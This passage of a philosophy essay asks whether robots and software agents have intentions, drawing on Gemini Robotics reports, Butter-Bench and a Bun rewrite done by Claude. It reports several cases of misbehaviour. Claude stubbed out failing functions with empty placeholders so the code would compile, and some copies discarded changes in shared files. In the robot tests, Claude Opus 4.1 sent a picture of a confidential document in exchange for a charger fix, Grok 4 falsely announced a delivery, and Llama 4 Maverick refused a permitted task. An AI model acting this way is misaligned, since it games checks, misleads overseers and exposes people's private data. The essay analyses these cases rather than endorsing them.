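A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in words into commands for a robot's motors. Google described one in *Gemini Robotics* (2025). It has two parts. The larger is a compressed model derived from Google's general-purpose Gemini model, and it runs in a data centre. It processes the latest images and an instruction such as "fold pants" in under 160 milliseconds. The smaller part runs on the robot's own computer and turns the result into a short series of movements. The robot starts to act on an image about a quarter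 of a second after receiving it, but because each series contains several movements, it can make about 50 a second.

The robot therefore always acts on slightly old images. If someone pulls the trousers away, the robot will carry on for a moment as if they were still there, as the playback on the desktop computer would. Unlike the playback, the robot then gets new images and changes its commands.

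The model learned its movements from thousands of hours of demonstrations, which operators recorded over 12 months by steering a fleet of two-armed robots by remote control. Google also trained it on web documents, code, images and video. On Dretske's theory, this training is a weak basis for saying that the robot has reasons of its own. Its camera signals control its arms because of what operators did when they saw similar trousers, not because the robot found out that folding them this way works. But apprentices also begin by copying, and the robot doesn't repeat a fixed routine, since it has to fit its movements to trousers lying in a new position.

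Robots can also share training. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google reported that a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could control a pair of small arms, a pair of larger industrial arms and a humanoid. The humanoid could do some tasks for which Google had collected data only on other robots. If intentions require an individual's own past, the humanoid wasn't trying to do these tasks, even when it succeeded.

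The body still makes a difference to what a model can do. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a version that works without an internet connection typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model's success rate on one unfamiliar robot rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the amount of data for each task increased. The joint positions it receives and the motor commands it sends are both numbers, and a simulator could supply and receive the same kinds of numbers.

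### When an object slips or a step fails

Gemini Robotics 1.5 can produce a line of text before it moves. In one example, a humanoid is packing a tennis ball and a water bottle into a bag. The text first describes picking up the ball, then, once the robot has grasped it, putting it in the bag. When the bottle later slips out of the robot's right hand and lands near its left, the next line describes picking it up with the left hand. R1 often failed when it had two bricks to choose from, but this robot dealt with the ball and then the bottle.

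Bridewell wanted a system to be able to report which intentions it was carrying out, and these lines look like such reports. They also affect what the robot does. The model takes in each line before producing the movement, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* found that robots made more progress on multi-step tasks when the model wrote these lines. But this doesn't show that every line correctly describes what produces the movement. A single example chosen by the developers also gives little idea of how often the robot recovers.

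For longer tasks, Google combines two models. A planner breaks the task into steps and checks whether each has succeeded, and an action model carries out the steps. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner might look up the weather forecast and then instruct the action model to pack the rain jacket. Google tried two planners with the same action model on eight tasks. Steps failed 44.5% of the time with a general-purpose planner and 22% of the time with a planner trained to reason about physical situations. Most of the improvement came from better plans, since failures in carrying out a step fell only from 13% to 9%.

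The 2026 versions can attempt longer tasks. Parada describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. She says that robots can now carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and can correct themselves if a step fails, but that they still need to move faster. A robot has to detect a failure before it can correct it. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports the developers' own test of whether the new planner could watch a video and tell which of five stages a task had reached. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The planner clearly picks up something about a task's progress, but a robot that relied on this judgement alone would sometimes repeat a finished step or leave one unfinished.

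### Language models at the wheel

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, 2025) removed the action model and connected language models to a wheeled robot without arms. At each turn, the model received information about the robot's surroundings and picked one action, such as driving a certain distance, taking a photo, looking at a map or sending a message. The full task was to bring someone butter, and the researchers also tested parts of it separately, five times for each model.

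The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks. Three people who steered the same robot through a web interface averaged 95%, although nobody had told them the tasks or the layout of the building beforehand. In one task, the person expecting the robot had left the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where the person was. The human operators always managed this, but none of the six models ever did. In another task, the robot had to wait until someone confirmed taking the butter, but Grok 4 announced its delivery and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later.

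The scores are for models from autumn 2025, so they are weak evidence of what newer models can do. The comparison with people is still useful because the robot was the same. Changing its controller more than doubled the success rate, whereas Izquierdo and Bührmann kept one network and changed its body. A missing person is also much like a charger that someone has carried away. A robot that drives to the marked place and carries on as if the person were there has a body and gets new images, but it isn't responding to the person's absence.

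The models also had trouble accounting for the body they were steering. Before the researchers told them that the robot had wheels, the models would try to drive it down stairs. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch the butter because it had no arms, although its instructions described the robot. Some of these robots failed to meet even Berkich's modest requirement that an agent represent itself, because their controllers represented their bodies badly.

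Sharrock and colleagues also tested how a model would behave under pressure. They let the robot's battery run low, made the model believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. Sharrock and colleagues suggest that it may not have understood that the document was confidential. It might have sent the same picture with a full battery, so the test does not establish that the low battery mattered to it.

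Unlike Searle's man inside the robot, a human operator knows that she is driving a robot and is trying to deliver butter with it. The intention is hers, and we need not suppose that the robot has another. But someone watching from the corridor might see the robot take the same route whether a person or a model controlled it. The claim that robots can have intentions through their relation to an environment therefore has to be about the whole system that senses, chooses and acts, which includes the operator when she is steering.

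### One set of weights in a chat window and a robot

Hansen and Xu's planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and produces only text. Developers decide what that text controls. Hansen and Xu connected the planner to Spot, a four-legged robot, which then fetched a snack. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* (2026) lists operating a computer and running code among the model's other uses. The same model could therefore order popcorn from a website or send a robot to fetch it.

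Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a robot has dropped a bottle next to its left hand, and asks what the robot should do. The chatbot replies that the robot should pick up the bottle with its left hand. A model controlling the robot might produce the same sentence, and the arm would then move. The chatbot's sentence is advice, and a person who gives the same advice over the phone needn't intend to pick up anything.

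If intention consists in a system's relation to its environment over time, a model's weights have no intention by themselves, just as a program on a disk has none. Only a particular running system that includes the weights could have one. One copy of the model might be answering a question about bottles while another is steering a robot arm towards a bottle, and only the second could be trying to pick one up.

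Whatever lets the robot recognise a bottle and choose the nearer hand is in the model's weights, so the model also has it when used in a chat window. Fodor or Searle could object that this account therefore leaves out the most important part. But the shared weights show only that both systems have an ability that the robot's intention would depend on. People can also know how to pick up a bottle without intending to.

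A chat model can do more than give advice if a person carries out each suggestion and types in what happened. The model's output then affects its later input through the person's actions. Hansen and Xu tested a similar arrangement by connecting their planner to an action model in a real robot, to an action model in a simulated robot, and to a person steering a robot remotely. In all three cases, the planner gave instructions and followed the results. If it was trying to get a job done when connected to the real robot's action model, it is hard to see why it wasn't in the other two cases.

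Google relies on simulated robots to judge its models, which weakens the reply that the physical robot, rather than the planner, has the intention. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that more than 90% of the trials during its development took place in simulation, and that simulated and real trials ranked the models in much the same order. But in the tests in *Gemini Robotics*, a model that wrote code to control two arms handed a banana from one to the other 54% of the time in simulation and 30% of the time on a real robot, where imperfect calibration and other noise got in the way. A physical body exposes a controller to difficulties that a simulation leaves out, but they don't explain why only a physical robot could be trying to do the task.

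### Eleven days of rewriting code

Okrent's conditions seemed to allow for a software agent that edits code, runs tests and edits again. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a large example. Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that rules out some common memory errors. He thought this would take a small team a year, but in May 2026 he used many copies of Anthropic's Claude to do it in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't a neutral witness. But Willison (2026) found evidence that his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was already using the Rust version.

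Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should correspond to patterns in the other, and Claude wrote the results down in a file. He then organised the work into about 50 loops. Typically, one copy of Claude made a change, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The system wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first.

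The compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, found about 16,000 errors. Sumner's system sorted these by the part of the program they came from and divided them among 64 copies of Claude. Once the program ran, its existing tests, which contain about a million checks, showed where it behaved differently from the original. Within two days of the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The tests eventually passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

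A program that received its inputs from a log could not have done any of this. Each error message depended on the code as it stood after the previous correction, much as the robot's next camera image depends on where its arm has moved. By the relational claim's standard, the compiler and tests were part of an environment that the agents changed and that affected what they did next.

The agents' aim is less clear. When Sumner first asked for the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compile but don't do the job of the original functions. If the code had been guaranteed to compile without errors, Claude would have had no reason to add the placeholders. By Ward and colleagues' test, this suggests that the agents intended to remove the errors rather than produce a working program. Sumner noticed the problem and changed the instructions, and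 the problem stopped within a few hours.

He did this repeatedly. Early on, some copies of Claude ran commands that set aside or discarded changes in files they shared with others, so he told them not to use those commands. For most of the 11 days he read the outputs and had Claude adjust the loops. A sceptic can therefore say that the lasting intention to move Bun to Rust was Sumner's. This seems right about the project as a whole, but it is less convincing about the many smaller tasks, such as finding out why a particular test failed, where Sumner hadn't worked out the answer or decided how to look for it.

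It is also unclear which system could have had an intention that lasted 11 days. Separate copies of Claude did the work, and a reviewer saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it. The copies coordinated through files, including the guide to translating patterns, a list of decisions about memory and lists of errors still to fix. Clark and Chalmers would compare these files to the notebook that serves as part of its owner's memory. A plan in such a file could also do some of what Bratman expected of a commitment, because later copies didn't reopen the decision to use Rust and instead worked out how to carry it out. But each copy followed the plan because someone had told it to, and it is hard to say whether the copies, files and loops together were committed to anything beyond following instructions.

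METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, so a model might finish much sooner. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't give reliable results above that. The figure shows how much work an agent can complete, which requires recovering from mistakes, but it doesn't measure how long an agent holds an intention or settle whether it has one.

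### A single reply

A chatbot that answers one question and keeps no memory of it is very different from Sumner's loops. Nothing outside it responds before it has finished its answer, and it then stops, so a reader's confusion has no effect on it.

A chatbot's answer still isn't quite like the playback, because a different question would have led to a different answer, whereas nothing in the room affects the playback. The guided robot in the corridor also made just one decision, yet it got the highest possible score for goal-directedness. A chatbot that reliably gives correct answers could score as high if the supposed goal is for its reply to answer the question. So mathematical tests of this kind don't require feedback during a task, although the relational claim seems to, because it is about dealings with an environment over time.

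A conversation is an intermediate case. When the user replies, the model receives the earlier messages along with the new one and can correct its earlier answers. A chatbot whose weights never change can therefore still deal with something over time, depending on how people use it.

### Whether a digital environment is enough

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that an agent could be intelligent without a body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and hold that symbols can be grounded without it. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict signals, understands causes and learns from experience, and they argue that none of these requires a body.

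Motivation requires an agent to rank some states above others, and the ranking has to come from something outside its symbols. Prediction doesn't require grounding, since language models predict text well from its statistical patterns. To understand causes, an agent has to act and find out what changes, but it can do this in any environment with consistent rules. To learn from experience, it has to be able to tell better states from worse ones and reach the better ones. Programs without bodies have learned by trial and error to play chess and Go better than people.

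Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It uses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. It might sell fixes for other people's code, compare what each kind of work earns and do more of what pays best. A person transfers money and gets it past checks that block bots, but does only what the agent asks. Sumner's agents already did some of this, since they wrote code, got results from outside and used them to decide what to correct.

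Ma and Narayanan say that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. This conclusion is about intelligence and doesn't directly apply to intention. A sceptic about machine intentions could accept it and add that such an algorithm has no goals of its own. In Ma and Narayanan's example, a person also sets the goal.

Ma and Narayanan also answer the objection that computers have bodies too, arguing that a computation doesn't depend on the physical form of the machine that performs it. But one could say the same about a robot's controller, which could run on a different chip. If the controller counts as embodied because of what it is connected to, the money-making agent is also connected to physical things, including servers, banks and the person who helps it. Their distinction works best as one between kinds of environment.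 Read that way, it supports their main point that a digital environment can have the consistent rules that learning requires. They concede that a digital environment as rich as the physical world would be hard to build, and they expect artificial intelligence will probably arise first in machines with bodies.

Some theories connect intelligence with an organism's need to keep itself alive. In the most disputed step of their argument, Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could take its place. Critics such as Fuchs wouldn't accept this, because they don't regard survival as one task among others.

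Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, tried to explain how things could matter to a program. They proposed that something is important to a system if it helps or hinders the system's goals, given what the system can do and what its environment allows, and if the system recognises this. A program that could always achieve its goals would have no concerns, because nothing would hinder it.

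Their program starts without any notion of its goals. It observes itself moving objects around and works out

- which state its behaviour seems to be aiming at;
- what has to be true before each action, and what the action changes;
- which conditions have to come before others if it is to reach the goal;
- what each action contributed to reaching it.

The program can then explain that it moved one block because it was in the way of another. This partly meets Anscombe's requirement that an agent understand what it is doing under a description. Botelho and colleagues call the result a "cold" concern because the program has the information that something is important to its goals but doesn't feel anything. They leave feeling for later research.

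But a program could be wrong about its own goals. If the robot with the fixed routine watched itself go two steps right every day, it might conclude that it wanted to be in cell 5. Botelho and colleagues accept that a system may see itself as having goals that don't actually determine its behaviour, and they describe more sophisticated systems that go on to adopt those goals and act on them. These systems have a better claim to intentions. Botelho and colleagues also respond to the objection that only living things have motives. They argue that a bacterium also just follows rules, those of physics and chemistry, and that creatures with a first-person point of view evolved from such beginnings. This answers the claim that nothing that follows rules could have concerns, but it doesn't show that interpreting its own behaviour is enough to give a program concerns, since bacteria presumably didn't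 get theirs that way.

Enactive philosophers, who follow Varela in explaining the mind by what living things do in their surroundings, would require more. In *Transforming Agency*, Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros (2024) argue that an agent must produce and maintain itself through its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interaction with its environment. They deny that language models are autonomous agents because they think these models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

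A long-running software agent does better on the third condition than a chatbot, because it keeps acting without a new message from a person at every step. It still doesn't maintain itself or originate its basic goals, but neither does a humanoid robot that puts away a watering can. Google trained the robot's model, a person tells it what to do, and people repair it. Like the other arguments from life, these conditions therefore give robots no advantage over software.

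In the comparison below, Sumner's agents are the example of a long-running software agent, and the human trials in Butter-Bench are the example of a remotely steered robot. A system has "something at stake" if the outcome matters to the system itself, and being breakable is not enough. Grouping the systems by whether they have a body would put the two robots together, but grouping them by whether a machine chooses actions and adjusts them to the results would put the self-guided robot with the software agent, because a person does this for the remotely steered robot.

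| | Sensing | Acting | Feedback | History | Something at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored program | None | None | None | Its authors' revisions | No |
| Single chatbot reply | The user's message | Writes text | None before it finishes | Training, but no memory of earlier conversations | No |
| Long-running software agent | Files, error messages, test results | Edits and runs code | Yes, from compilers and tests | Training, plus files from earlier work | Not for the agent, though the project can fail |
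| Remotely steered robot | Camera and map | Drives and sends messages | Yes, through the operator | Mainly the operator's | Only for the operator |
| Self-guided robot | Camera images and joint positions | Moves its body and objects | Yes, from new images and readings | Training, largely on people's demonstrations | It can break, but it doesn't maintain itself |
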